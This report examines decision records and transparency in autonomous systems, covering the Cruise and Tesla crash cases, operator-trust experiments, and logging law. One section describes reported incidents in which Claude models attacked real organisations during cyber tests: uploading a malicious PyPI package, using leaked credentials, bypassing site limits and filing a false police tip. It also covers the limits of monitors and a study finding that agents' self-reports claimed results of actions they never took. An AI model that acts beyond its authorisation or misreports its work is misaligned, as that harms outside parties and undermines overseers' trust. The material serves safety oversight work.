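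Cruise hired the engineering firm Exponent to find the technical cause. Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet* summarises three errors Exponent identified. The car failed to detect where the woman was, misidentified which part of the car had hit her, and was wrong about its own location. Together these errors led it to drive on instead of making an emergency stop.

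The car had therefore registered a collision, but its model of the collision was badly wrong. Pulling out of traffic can be sensible after a light knock to the side, but it is extremely dangerous with a person underneath the car. Engineers could improve detection close to the car, where this failure began. They could also change the action-selection rule so that the car stays still after any possible contact with a person until a human has checked. The second change seems safer because it would still work if detection failed again, though it would sometimes leave cars blocking the road.

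Exponent's analysis could not show what Cruise's staff knew or what they told regulators. The law firm Quinn Emanuel investigated that separately, interviewing 88 employees and contractors and reviewing over 200,000 documents (Rogerson, 2024, *Accident report slams Cruise leadership*). Exponent also judged that a human driver would have done better, which may well be right but depends on assumptions about the driver that no log from the car could confirm.

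Cruise had a 45-second video that showed the dragging. According to Electrek (2024), Cruise said it had tried to send regulators the whole video, but "internet connectivity issues" meant they got only part of it. On 24 October, California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permits. In a statement, Cruise acknowledged one of the department's reasons, which was that the company had not disclosed at a meeting the morning after the crash that the car moved forward and dragged the woman.

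A video that ends when the car first stops can mislead viewers about the crash even if every frame is genuine. A hash chain would reveal the missing ending only if the regulator already had a hash from after the cut. A simpler safeguard is to send a short written timeline with the video, including the time of the car's last movement, so the recipient can see at once that the video ends too early.

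The biggest changes were to the company. Cruise's chief executive, Kyle Vogt, resigned, and the company dismissed nine other executives and laid off 24% of its staff, according to Axios' *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident* (2024). A judge at the state's utilities regulator ordered Cruise to attach the law firm's report to its settlement proposal, a Cruise filing shows. By then the regulator no longer had to rely on the company's own summary. Even published reports can be misunderstood. Luu, who published notes on the law firm's report, read five news stories about it and suspected that four of the writers had not read it.

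### Tesla, Key Largo, 2019

On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S through an intersection in Key Largo, Florida, at about 62 mph while reaching for a phone he had dropped. The car was using Autopilot, Tesla's driver-assistance system, which the driver must supervise. It hit a parked SUV that Naibel Benavides Leon and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, were standing beside, killing her and severely injuring him. To an outsider, the crash looked like ordinary distracted driving.

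The family's lawyers wanted to know what Autopilot had detected and planned, but Tesla said it could not find the data. In late 2024, more than five years after the crash, the court allowed an outside expert to copy the memory of the car's computer, according to Electrek (2025). The lawyers took a copy to a hacker called greentheonly, known online for recovering data from damaged Teslas. He found key data within minutes, according to a Washington Post report quoted in FlowingData's *Hacker accesses crash data against Tesla in $243m ruling*.

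The hacker used the data to make an annotated video of what he said Autopilot had registered. It showed the system planning a path straight through the parked vehicle, according to PC Gamer's *Tesla claimed to have lost key evidence in wrongful death suit*. This gave the jury evidence about Autopilot's part in the crash as well as the driver's. The hacker did not testify, so his video is best treated as one expert's reading of the data.

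Electrek also reports that the car sent the data to Tesla's servers within minutes of the crash. According to Electrek, Tesla wrongly told police that the computer's copy was corrupted, and admitted having the data only when shown forensic evidence of the transfer. Tesla's lawyers object to the allegation of a cover-up. The forensic evidence can show that a file existed and where the car sent it, but not whether anyone at Tesla hid it deliberately.

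The data also could not show how to divide the blame. Tesla argues that McGee overrode Autopilot by pressing the accelerator in the seconds before the crash, according to techyes' *Tesla wrongful death verdict court toss*. If so, both Autopilot's planned path and McGee's use of the accelerator affected what the car did. In August 2025, the jury found McGee 67% responsible and Tesla 33%. Marquette University Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla* (2025) reports that Tesla's share of the compensation was more than $42 million and that the jury added $200 million in punitive damages.

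Judge Beth Bloom has since refused to overturn the verdict, writing that the evidence "more than supports" it. CBT News expects Tesla to appeal. The Spokesman-Review reports that the verdict has given momentum to other cases against the company. Angulo and Benavides Leon's sister told the paper they had turned down a confidential settlement because they wanted the public to know how Tesla had behaved, including in the fight over the data.

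A memory card inside the car's main computer was apparently a simpler place to look. Philip Koopman, a specialist in automated vehicle safety, says in Insurance Journal's *Digging Into Tesla's Liability in Crash Case* (2025) that the card can hold data going back to the day of purchase. Its proprietary format makes the data hard to extract, and he advises anyone involved in a serious Tesla crash to make sure nobody touches the computer. Someone suing the manufacturer can make only limited use of a record that only the manufacturer can easily find and decode.

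### Anthropic's cybersecurity tests, 2026

In 2026, the AI company Anthropic found that its Claude models had broken into real organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. The models had to retrieve hidden information from a fictional target. They were told they had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left them connected.

In the most serious incident, Claude Mythos 5 put a package containing malicious code on PyPI, a public library that supplies most Python software. Fifteen outside computers installed it, and the model used credentials leaked by one of them to enter a security company's live database. PyPI removed the package within an hour. The affected companies could see an attack, but they could not have told from their own logs that the attacker was a language model taking a test.

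*Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026) described the incidents as closer to operational failures, because Claude had repeatedly written in the transcripts that it was in a simulation. Anthropic withdrew that interpretation in September, saying in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* that it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed based on what Claude wrote.

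It changed its view partly because of experiments that reran the model from chosen points in the transcript. At action 67, Mythos 5 was about to commit to uploading the package. Researchers edited the evidence available to it there, and then measured what it wrote and did:

| Evidence at action 67 | Wrote that the target might be real | Acted outside the test environment |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | about 11% | about 45% |
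| Added signs of the real internet | 88% | about 45% |
| Added signs of a simulation | almost never | about 45% |

Signs that the target was real changed what the model wrote but had no clear effect on what it did. If the model had acted mainly because it believed the target was simulated, it should have attacked less often when the evidence suggested the target was real. It did stop uploading the package by the original route when the output included an explicit statement that the host was on the public internet, though in 22% of those reruns it looked for a simulated way to do the same thing.

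A reminder to stay within the task's scope worked only briefly. The model stopped in 90% of reruns when the reminder was the last thing it had read, but in 40% when three of its own turns came in between. This suggests that the model tended to carry on with whatever it was already doing, a cause that never appears in its written reasoning.

Anthropic also showed separate copies of Mythos 5 each tool result from the run on its own. The copies judged that 79% of the results probably came from real systems, whereas the model had clearly recognised such evidence in only about 1% of its actions during the run. This comparison overstates the gap, because the copies were asked directly whether the evidence looked real, while the original model had to raise the question itself and did not discuss it in 27% of its actions. It attributed the results to the simulation in 72% of its actions, which is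 more informative than the gap.

The transcripts also showed that failures that would have looked alike to the victims had different causes. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but assumed the attack was allowed because the company shared a name with the fictional target. When researchers added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, the model went ahead much less often. Clearer instructions about permitted targets would probably help with Opus 4.7, whereas Mythos 5 seems to need different training.

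An internal research model looked more careful in its transcript than it was. After attacking several outside systems, it recognised the name of a real company, declared the company out of scope and stopped. But when researchers reran the model from that point, it stopped within ten actions only 5.5% of the time. A transcript records only one of many ways a run could have gone, and the original run may have been lucky.

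Researchers could not establish whether Mythos 5 actually believed it was in a simulation. They used software that translates the network's internal numbers into sentences. Its output contained signs of a real environment at 44 of the 234 actions where the model wrote about a simulation. Anthropic treats this as weak evidence because the software can produce false statements. The company also found no single root cause in the model's training. It has agreed to let METR, a nonprofit evaluator, investigate independently, which is worthwhile because Anthropic has so far mostly studied its own product with its own tools.

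Anthropic has since added monitors that can block actions as they happen, new tests before release, and stricter rules for outside testers. It reports that the blocking monitors reliably catch this kind of behaviour. But a separate monitor that reviews the model's written reasoning afterwards would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the reasoning led it to classify the targets as simulated. A monitor for this behaviour should check the actual network connections and give them more weight than the model's description of them.

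### The false police tip

Anthropic had transcripts of every test as soon as it ran, but took months to find the incidents in them. It searched about 141,000 transcripts after OpenAI disclosed a similar incident in July, according to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026). That search missed a set of transcripts from tests with internet access, including one that recorded a January incident Anthropic found only in August. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. Software picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The wider search found the same four incidents and no others of similar severity.

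A smaller incident is a clearer example of the harm of reading decision records late. On 18 July, Claude Haiku 4.5 was carrying out example tasks on randomly selected web pages when it reached a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders. It filled in the tip form, writing that it recalled seeing "someone matching the description" near the scene. The page contained no description of the killer, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026).

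The police did not know about the submission until Anthropic told them. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that they then found the tip in the site's records, marked as spam and never forwarded to investigators. CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* (2026) reports that Anthropic notified them on 7 October. That was 81 days after the submission. The police called the delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable". News reports put that delay at two months.

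Anthropic and the police site both had a record of the tip all that time, but no person or software checked the transcripts soon enough to act. The spam filter happened to prevent any harm to the investigation, though it would not have helped if the form had cancelled someone's appointment or ordered a delivery.

This failure should have been easy to catch, because spotting it requires no judgment about the model's reasoning. Software could hold every form an agent tries to submit to an outside website until a person approves it, or at least list it for someone to read that day. Bot Mutiny reports that Claude's instructions prohibited logging in, entering personal data or submitting anything destructive, but did not prohibit submitting forms. A daily list would probably have exposed that gap within a day or two.

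Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes other cases in which Claude exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, or worked around a restriction to reach data that required a token or a fee. Anthropic judges that these cases had minimal effect and were much less severe than the cybersecurity incidents. Southern's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (2026) also reports that the company has turned off live web access for its internal evaluations. Anthropic says that access will stay off until it confirms that its monitoring reliably catches such behaviour.

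### Why four cases are weak evidence

These cases are good evidence that decision records can reveal causes that were invisible from outside. They don't show how often records do this, because all four became well known partly through what the records contained. Suppose records reveal the cause in 30 of 100 serious failures. If detailed accounts are published for 24 of those 30 but only 7 of the other 70, then the records will have revealed the cause in 24 of the 31 published cases, or 77%. Someone who read only those accounts would think that records reveal the cause more than twice as often as they do.

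The cases also don't show how common the failures are. Measuring that requires counting the runs in which nothing went wrong as well. The UK's AI Security Institute did this when it tested Mythos 5 with internet access deliberately switched on. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model took unsanctioned actions affecting real people and organisations in 9 of 43 runs, or 21% (95% confidence interval roughly 11% to 35%). This rate applies to one kind of test, with the model's usual cyber safeguards switched off.

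The records' effect on later safety is also hard to isolate. Uber changed its software, its supervision of operators and its organisation after the Tempe crash, so any of these changes could explain a better safety record. Cruise's permits were suspended for what it had failed to disclose as well as for what its car had done. In every case, investigators also used other evidence, such as interviews, footage from a camera pointed at the operator or reruns of the model.

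In a direct test, two groups of investigators would examine the same failures, one with the full decision records and the other with only video and outward behaviour. Researchers would need to know the causes in advance, which they could do by planting faults in a simulator, much as Whalen and colleagues did with aircraft software. The comparison would show how many more causes the first group found, how much sooner it found them, and how often a plausible but misleading record led it to the wrong cause.

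## Do operators decide better when they can see the system's reasons?

Operators usually decide somewhat better when they can see a system's reasons, mainly because they accept good advice more often. In the largest set of comparable experiments, operators did not become clearly better at rejecting bad advice, and in one earlier experiment they became worse at it. Accident investigators can spend weeks on a decision record, but operators may have only half a minute, so designers have to choose which reasons to show them.

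### Three levels of information

Many designers of these displays use a model from the US Army Research Laboratory, which Chen, Procci and colleagues (2014) describe in *Situation Awareness–Based Agent Transparency*. They started from the engineer Mica Endsley's account of situation awareness, in which a person notices the elements of a situation, understands what they mean together and predicts what will happen next. Their model gives the operator matching information about the machine. A drone that proposes a new route might display this (the example is invented):

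| Level | What the operator learns | Drone's display |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | What the system is doing and proposes to do | Flying to search area B. Proposes to go north around the ridge |
| 2 | Why, and within what limits | Wind on the direct route is 45 km/h and the limit is 35. The northern route is 3 km longer |
| 3 | What it expects to happen, and how sure it is | Arrival in 14 minutes instead of 11, with 22% battery left. Wind forecast uncertain after 15:00 |

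Suppose controllers closed the airspace north of the ridge ten minutes ago. An operator who knows this can see from level 2 that the drone chose its route using wind and distance but not the closure. With level 1 alone, the operator could still reject the route, but would not know whether the drone had data indicating that the airspace was open. Chen and colleagues don't insist on all three levels. When time is short, the proposed action and its expected result may be enough.

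They expected extra information to increase workload, because operators have more to read, though good graphics could limit this. They did not expect trust to rise in general. A display that reveals an unreliable system should lower trust in it. Their aim was calibrated trust, which matches how reliable the system really is and leads operators to accept its advice when it is right and override it when it is wrong. They name the possible outcomes using terms from signal detection theory:

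| | Operator accepts | Operator rejects |
|---|---|---|
| Advice is right | Hit | Miss |
| Advice is wrong | False alarm | Correct rejection |

They add one more outcome, in which the operator rightly overrides a bad plan but replaces it with another bad one. This can't happen in most of the experiments below, because they offer only two options, one of which is always right.

### The first tests of the model

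Mercado, Rupp and colleagues (2016) tested the model in *Intelligent Agent Transparency in Human–Agent Teaming for Multi-UxV Management*. Participants directed several unmanned vehicles in simulated missions. Barnes, Chen and Hill (2017) report in *Humans and Autonomy* that each participant completed 24 scenarios: eight with level 1 alone, eight with levels 1 and 2, and eight with all three. In each scenario, a software agent offered two plans and marked plan A as its preference. Alerts showed that plan A was better in 63% of scenarios and plan B in the other 37%.

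Participants accepted more of the good advice and rejected more of the bad with either of the fuller displays. Their trust rose when they saw all three levels. They took no longer to respond and reported no higher workload, so the drawback Chen and colleagues had expected did not appear.

These results are encouraging, but each person saw only about three wrong recommendations per display. The agent was also wrong more than a third of the time, which gave people an unusually good reason to check it. Chen and Barnes helped devise the model and were also among the researchers who tested it.

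Later experiments from the same programme gave mixed results. In one, telling operators what the agent was uncertain about improved their choices, most clearly their correct rejections, but did not significantly raise trust. In another, with a small robot accompanying an infantry squad, showing the robot's reasons raised trust, but adding its predictions and uncertainty did not.

### Seventeen experiments in safety-critical work

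Van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir (2022) looked for all the controlled experiments of this kind published since 2000. For their review, *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance*, they narrowed 1,714 search results to 17 studies, about half of them military. They found a promising overall effect of transparency where people respond to a system's proposals or supervise it and step in when needed. The evidence was weaker where people only watched the system.

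Transparency improved situation awareness in some of the nine studies that measured it and made no difference in others. Only two studies found that it increased workload. Three experiments found that it helped people judge proposals more accurately, but the results for speed conflicted.

Three experiments with licensed nuclear plant operators show that display design matters. In the first two, the screen showed automatic activity next to the relevant equipment, and operators responded faster to faults and reported less workload. In the third, an automated agent ran the whole plant and separate displays listed its activities. Operators noticed fewer deviations and checked system information less often with these displays than without them. The extra displays may have drawn attention away from the plant, but the type of automation also differed from the first two experiments.

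Twelve of the 17 studies used non-experts, mostly students, and sample sizes ranged from 10 to 176. In a later experiment, van de Merwe, Mallam and colleagues (2024) asked 34 professional navigators to interpret information from a system that steers ships away from collisions. *Agent Transparency and Human Performance in Supervisory Control*, a dissertation that includes this work, reports effects on situation awareness and task performance but not on workload. This is useful evidence from experts, but the navigators were interpreting a display rather than deciding whether to overrule the system.

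### Better at accepting, not at rejecting

A research group at the University of Western Australia has studied most closely how operators decide whether to accept or reject a system's advice. In *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use*, Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft (2024) had 131 students choose which of two unmanned vehicles to send on each of 200 missions. For each choice, the students had 25 seconds to weigh travel time, fuel use and the risk of discovery, including the effects of conditions such as rain. An automated adviser recommended one vehicle and was right 75% of the time.

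For half the missions, a basic display showed how heavily the adviser weighted each factor. For the other half, a full display also showed how it had scored each vehicle. If the adviser had left out the rain, the map showed a rain symbol but the adviser's bar chart didn't, so an attentive student could spot the mistake.

The table gives the averages from this experiment, alongside an analysis by Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptable Automation Transparency*, of six experiments that the group had run with the same or similar tasks:

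| Outcome | 2024 experiment, basic → full display | Six experiments together |
|---|---|---|
| Right advice accepted | 86% → 91% | Increased |
| Wrong advice rejected | 72% → 73% | No clear change |
| Time for a correct decision | 11.7 → 10.7 seconds | Decreased |
| Workload | 4.5 → 4.2 out of 10 | Decreased |
| Trust | 2.4 → 2.6 out of 5 | Increased |

Researchers often express such differences as Cohen's d, the difference divided by the spread of the scores, where 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. In the 2024 experiment, the effect on accepting correct advice was medium, at 0.57 to 0.70, and the effect on workload was at most 0.20. The one-percentage-point change in how often operators rejected wrong advice could easily be due to chance.

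The adviser was right three-quarters of the time, so these rates mean that students chose the right vehicle on about 82.5% of missions with the basic display and 86.5% with the full one. They would have scored 75% by accepting every recommendation. In 20 earlier practice missions without advice, they scored about 83%, and they were still learning, so their unaided scores would probably have risen. The basic display may therefore have added nothing to what students could do alone, and the full display may have added perhaps a few points.

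### Why higher trust can be a bad sign

The adviser in the 2024 experiment was equally reliable with both displays, so better advice can't explain the rise in trust. The rise might still have been justified if students had trusted the adviser too little before, and they did reject less of its good advice. But trust would also rise if the bar charts simply looked professional. Researchers can distinguish these cases by counting how often people accept wrong advice, but not by using a questionnaire.

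The full display also made students more inclined to agree with the adviser, whether or not it was right. In the 2024 experiment, this did not lead them to accept more wrong advice, because they had also become better at telling right advice from wrong. But Tatasciore and colleagues cite a 2021 experiment by Bhaskara and others in which more transparency led people to reject fewer wrong recommendations and made them worse overall at telling the two apart.

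People may accept a detailed explanation instead of checking the advice, and this seems more likely when the adviser is usually right. *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability* compared two levels of detail with a more reliable and a less reliable adviser. According to Tatasciore and colleagues' summary, more detail helped people reject errors from the less reliable adviser but not from the more reliable one. That could explain why Mercado and colleagues found a gain in correct rejections with an agent that was right only 63% of the time. It is also worrying, because in both experiments the benefit appeared with an adviser that was wrong too often to be put into service.

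Users of software agents have a related problem, because the agent itself often writes the account they rely on. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026) found that such reports mentioned only about 9% of the actions the agents had carried out. Most unsupported claims were results that an agent reported without having taken the action that would have produced them. A user can't check such a claim from the report alone. The vehicle experiments avoided this problem because the adviser's bar charts showed its actual calculation, including mistakes that the operator needed to catch and that an unfaithful explanation could have hidden.

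The *Review of Explainable Decision Support and Adaptive Human-Machine Interfaces for Automation Transparency* (2025) finds that, for autonomous ships, explanations improve operators' understanding more consistently than their trust. Explanations can succeed without increasing trust, because an operator who understands a poor system better should trust it less.

### Can design or training reduce over-reliance?

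Designers have tried several remedies with limited success, and keeping explanations short is among the more promising. Barnes and colleagues describe a convoy experiment in which brief written reasons for a route change led people to accept bad advice less often, while unnecessary information hurt their performance.

Showing the system's confidence is less clearly useful. In the 2024 vehicle experiment, about half the students also saw whether the adviser was "highly" or "somewhat" confident. They rejected 74% of its errors when it was somewhat confident and 64% when it was highly confident. Relying more on highly confident advice was sensible, because it was right 90% of the time, compared with 60% for somewhat confident advice. But the gains and losses roughly cancelled out, and students who saw the confidence ratings did no better overall than those who didn't.

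Another approach is to let operators request the reasons, in the hope that they will then read them properly. Tatasciore and colleagues tested this in 2025 with groups of 73 and 88 students. The students requested the full display on only 41% of missions, although doing so took no extra time, and they made no better choices than with a fixed display. About a fifth never requested it. Students requested it more often when a mission looked difficult, but not when a mistake would cost them more money.

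A more radical option is to show the analysis without a recommendation, so operators have to think for themselves. *Deciphering Automation Transparency* (Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues, 2025) tested this on 142 students. Without recommendations, students were better at noticing when the system's information was wrong, which suggests they read it more carefully. But they chose the right vehicle less often and took longer. Removing the recommendation would make sense mainly where an unnoticed error is much worse than a slow or slightly poorer choice.

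Training might help more than these experiments suggest, because most participants were beginners. In the second of the 2025 experiments, the full display gave no measurable advantage to students who used it in their first block of 50 missions. In the third block, students with the full display were better at telling right advice from wrong, with an effect of 0.60. Practice with plenty of wrong advice and immediate feedback seems a sensible next step, though a test team would need to confirm that it increases correct rejections in particular.

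### How to test a display

A test team can adapt the method of these experiments to compare a basic and a full display for the rerouting drone. For example, twenty operators could each judge 50 proposed routes with each display, half of them starting with the full one so that practice doesn't favour either. In 10 of the 50 proposals, the team would insert an error that makes the route wrong, such as leaving out the closed airspace or miscalculating the wind. A few of the correct proposals would contain an error too small to make the route wrong. Tatasciore and colleagues included such cases so that people could not simply reject every proposal in which they spotted a mistake.

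The results might look like this (the numbers are invented):

| | Basic display | Full display |
|---|---|---|
| Right routes accepted | 640 of 800 (80%) | 760 of 800 (95%) |
| Wrong routes rejected | 140 of 200 (70%) | 100 of 200 (50%) |
| All correct decisions | 780 of 1,000 (78%) | 860 of 1,000 (86%) |
| Average trust, out of 5 | 3.1 | 3.9 |

Operators are more accurate overall with the full display and trust it more, but they accept 100 wrong routes instead of 60. The full display prevents 120 needless rejections and adds 40 wrong acceptances, so it is better only if accepting a wrong route is less than three times as harmful as rejecting a right one. If a needless rejection wastes a few minutes and a wrong acceptance can mean losing the drone, the team should keep the basic display or redesign the full one.

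The standard measure of how well people tell right advice from wrong would not have revealed this. It is called d′ ("d-prime"). If H is the share of right advice accepted, F the share of wrong advice accepted, and z converts a share into a position on the bell curve, then:

- d′ = z(H) − z(F)
- basic display: z(0.80) − z(0.30) = 0.84 + 0.52 ≈ 1.37
- full display: z(0.95) − z(0.50) = 1.64 − 0 ≈ 1.64

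So d′ improves even though operators catch fewer errors, because the gain in accepting right routes outweighs the loss. A companion measure, c = −½ × (z(H) + z(F)), gets lower as people lean more strongly toward accepting, and it falls from −0.16 to −0.82. Both measures are useful, but a team that reports them should always give the two separate rates as well.

The choice also depends on how often the drone will be wrong in service. If only 5% of its proposals are wrong, the full display would prevent about 142 needless rejections per 1,000 proposals and add 10 wrong acceptances. It would then be worth having unless a wrong acceptance does more than 14 times as much harm as a needless rejection. This assumes that operators catch the same share of errors when errors are rare, which is doubtful given how they behave with reliable advisers. The team could check this by running a longer session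 with few errors. The session would still need many wrong proposals in total, because with only 20 per display, a difference of 14 rejections against 10 could easily be due to chance.

Operators in a quiet laboratory may also do better than operators at work. The Department of Defense advises testers to allow for stress, workload and fatigue, and warns that its methods rely on people responding predictably, which they may not do under pressure. Tatasciore and colleagues note that, in earlier experiments, transparency did not appear to offset the harm that time pressure or a second task did to people's decisions. A realistic drone test would therefore give operators other tasks, such as answering radio calls.

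To find out why operators accept wrong routes, the team needs to know what the operators understood at the time. Green, Armstrong and Mantua (2023), in *Scientific Measurement of Situation Awareness in Operational Testing*, caution against relying on surveys in which operators rate their own awareness, because these ratings match objective measures poorly. Factual questions, such as which airspace is closed, are better. One established method freezes the simulation and hides the screen while the operator answers. Another leaves the simulation running and times the answers. Both interrupt the work, so Green and colleagues suggest using them in short, separate sessions rather than during a full-scale exercise.

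Wojton, Vickers and colleagues (2021) argue in *Characterizing Human-Machine Teaming Metrics for Test and Evaluation* that mission outcomes alone can't reveal a team's weaknesses. If an operator sends a drone through closed airspace and it meets no other aircraft, the mission will count as a success, but the test should still score the decision as a false alarm.

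## What do laws, military policy and standards require, and who may read the records?

None of the US, UN or EU rules discussed here requires an autonomous system to record why it made each choice. The UN's driving rules and the EU's logging duties mainly cover events and outputs. US defence policy calls for systems whose decision-making people can understand, but doesn't require them to record their decisions. Access to a system's records depends largely on purchase contracts, privacy laws and, at the leading AI companies, agreements they negotiate themselves.

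| Rule | Whom it binds | When it applies | How close it comes to the reasons for a choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Directive 3000.09 | The US Department of Defense | Since 2012, rewritten in January 2023 | Staff must be able to explain the technology in general |
| US Manual 5000.101 | Defence programme managers and operational testers | Since 9 December 2024 | Testers assess whether people can interpret decisions |
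| UN Regulation No. 185 | Manufacturers seeking approval in countries that apply it | Late January 2027 at the earliest | Events, images and sensor data |
| UN global technical regulation | Governments that voted for it | Adopted in June 2026, needs national law | Much the same as Regulation No. 185 |
| EU AI Act, logging | Providers and professional users of high-risk systems | August 2026 in the original text, later dates proposed | Events |
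| EU AI Act, right to explanation | Organisations that use high-risk systems to decide about people | August 2026 in the original text | The "main elements" of a decision |

### US military policy

Directive 3000.09, on autonomy in weapons, binds the Department of Defense directly and suppliers only through their contracts. Commanders and operators must be able to exercise appropriate human judgment over the use of force, and senior officials must approve certain autonomous weapons before development and again before fielding. Operators need a readily understandable interface that shows the system's status. The directive also calls for technologies and data sources that the relevant staff can understand, audit and explain.

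These duties concern how a weapon works in general. The makers of a sentinel robot could probably meet them by explaining how it recognises an enemy, even if the robot kept no record of why it fired on a particular occasion.

The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024), on operational and live-fire testing of AI-enabled and autonomous systems, requires programme managers to give the test team access to the developer's datasets and trained models, along with the necessary data rights. Testers are also supposed to help shape contracts so that they get the model's architecture, trained parameters and training settings in enough detail to check the developer's performance results. With the trained parameters, a test team could run probes and interventions that require access to the model's internals.

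The manual requires operational testers to assess how far people can interpret the model's decisions and whether users can predict what the system will do, including when it leaves its expected limits. Testers must also collect data on the system's ability to perceive its environment, "process associated logic" and carry out its tasks. They would probably need internal data to judge how it processes logic. But the manual sets no pass mark for interpretability and does not require a decision record, so two programmes could comply with very different amounts of evidence.

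The larger gap is the manual's scope. It concentrates on supervised learning, in which a model learns from labelled examples, and excludes reinforcement learning, generative AI and "other advanced types of AI" until test procedures for them mature. The manual would cover the night-time cyclist detector if an army vehicle carried one, but not a drone planner that learned by trial and error or a language-model agent that plans supply runs. The department's general test rules still apply to the planner and the agent, but the detailed rights to data and models do not extend to some of the systems that are hardest to interpret.

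The Department of Defense requires testers to withhold an independent test dataset from developers, who could otherwise train the model to pass the test.

### The UN driving rules

The UN vehicle forum adopted two documents on 24 June 2026, UN Regulation No. 185 and a global technical regulation, because countries approve cars in different ways. Regulation No. 185 belongs to a 1958 treaty, under which an authority approves a type of vehicle before sale and other members accept that approval. The global technical regulation belongs to a 1998 treaty that includes the US, Canada and China, which are not members of the 1958 treaty. A government that voted for the global regulation must start its own process for adopting it, but does not have to make it law.

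No manufacturer can have an approval under Regulation No. 185 before late January 2027, because the six months for objections run from the UN's notice of 30 July. UN News had expected the new rules to take effect about a month after the vote, which was too early for this regulation.

A co-chair of the drafting group explained to governments that the rules rely more on the manufacturer's safety management, its safety case and its reports from vehicles in use than on "strict test methods and pass/fail criteria". The explanation appears in *Information on the amendments introduced*, from UNECE, the UN commission that hosts the forum. A safety case is a written argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough. Manufacturers must show that their system poses no unreasonable risk and drives at least as well as a competent human.

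Approval authorities can therefore learn some reasons for the car's decisions that its recorder, the DSSAD, may leave out. In the cyclist example, the safety case might include the rule that the planner brakes only when the predicted chance of a collision exceeds 10%, and the justification for that number. An official who has read it would know to ask whether the threshold was to blame, but the injured cyclist's lawyer wouldn't know to ask this with only the recorder's data.

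UNECE's *ADS guidance and interpretation document* specifies that the interface for retrieving the recorder's data must follow a publicly available standard, whether the data are stored in the car or elsewhere. That would remove one obstacle in disputes like Tesla's, where a proprietary format made the data hard to read. Records of the automated feature turning on and off must also be available on the car's own display, but with limits on who can see the times, for data protection. In a rental car, for example, these limits could prevent a customer from seeing when the previous one drove home.

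US law limits who may read a vehicle's event data recorder, even if it has a standard plug. The Driver Privacy Act of 2015 makes the recorder's data the property of the vehicle's owner or lessee. Others normally need consent, a court order or another of a few legal grounds, such as a federal safety investigation. But the federal definition of these recorders excludes audio and video, so the Act leaves unclear who controls the camera images that would matter most in the cyclist case.

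### The EU AI Act

The logging articles of the AI Act, the best-known law on AI records, apply to "high-risk" systems, such as software that ranks job applicants or assesses people's creditworthiness. They do not directly cover two of the main subjects of autonomy testing. Weapons are excluded because the Act exempts military uses. Cars and aircraft are regulated under separate EU laws, which must take the Act's requirements into account later.

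For the systems it does cover, the Act divides visibility between several articles:

- Article 12: the system must be able to log events automatically throughout its life, to help people identify risks and monitor its operation.
- Article 13: the organisation using it must get enough information to interpret its output, including, where relevant, how to collect and read the logs.
- Articles 19 and 26: the provider and the user must each keep the logs under their control for at least six months, unless another law sets a different period.
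- Article 86: a person whom certain high-risk systems significantly affect can ask for a clear explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision.

Suppose a recruiter uses software to score job applicants and rejects everyone below 50. The log entry for one rejected applicant reads "application 4471, score 38, model version 3, 10:14". It shows when the applicant was scored and by which model version, but not that a two-year gap in employment lowered the score by 20 points. Article 12 of the EU AI Act lists the log's purposes but requires few specific fields, except for remote biometric identification, where the log must include the period of use, the reference database and the input that produced a match. The applicant could ask for the main elements of the decision under Article 86, but the Act sets no technical test for whether the answer accurately describes how the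 software produced the score. A provider that stores only scores may have to reconstruct the reason afterwards.

Six months can also be too short. An applicant who first suspects discrimination after eight months may find that the log has been deleted. This is less of a problem for crash investigators, who usually know on the day of the crash which record to preserve.

The Act's original text applies the high-risk duties from 2 August 2026 to systems on the Act's list, which includes recruitment and credit scoring, and from 2 August 2027 to AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to no later than 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, respectively. Whether the logging duties already bind a provider depends on the outcome of that amendment.

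The international standards bodies ISO and IEC have drafted ISO/IEC 24970, *AI system logging*, which sets out common capabilities and an information model for recording events in AI systems. Standards like this one, or IEEE 7001 on transparency, are voluntary unless a law or contract makes them binding. But under the EU AI Act, a company that follows a standard the EU has officially recognised is presumed to meet the matching legal duty, so the fields a logging standard specifies could matter more in practice than Article 12 itself.

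### Where the law deals with withheld records

Unlike the UN rules, the UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 makes it a crime to give authorities false safety information about a self-driving vehicle or to withhold such information. The penalties are heavier if someone later dies or is seriously injured in connection with the matter concealed. The Act also provides for inspectors who investigate incidents to prevent more of them rather than to assign blame. The government planned to have the full system running in the second half of 2027. A duty to disclose safety information would suit the Cruise case better than a requirement to record more types of data, because Cruise had the video and its regulators did not have all of it.

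Aviation has long kept accident investigation separate from assigning blame. Under Annex 13 to the Chicago Convention, which sets international rules, a state's accident investigators take charge of the flight recorders solely to prevent future accidents. States must also protect cockpit voice recordings from other uses unless an authority decides that the benefit of disclosure outweighs the harm to future investigations. Pilots have less reason to object to being recorded when their employer can't freely replay the recordings. Operators of automated vehicles, who may be filmed all day, could reasonably ask for the same protection.

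### Rights that testers have to buy

Testers who have no right to read a system must treat it as a black box, even if it is fully readable. Porter and colleagues report that this had already happened with several military systems by 2020. They recommend that testers obtain rights to the decision-making software, its learning process and the data it generates.

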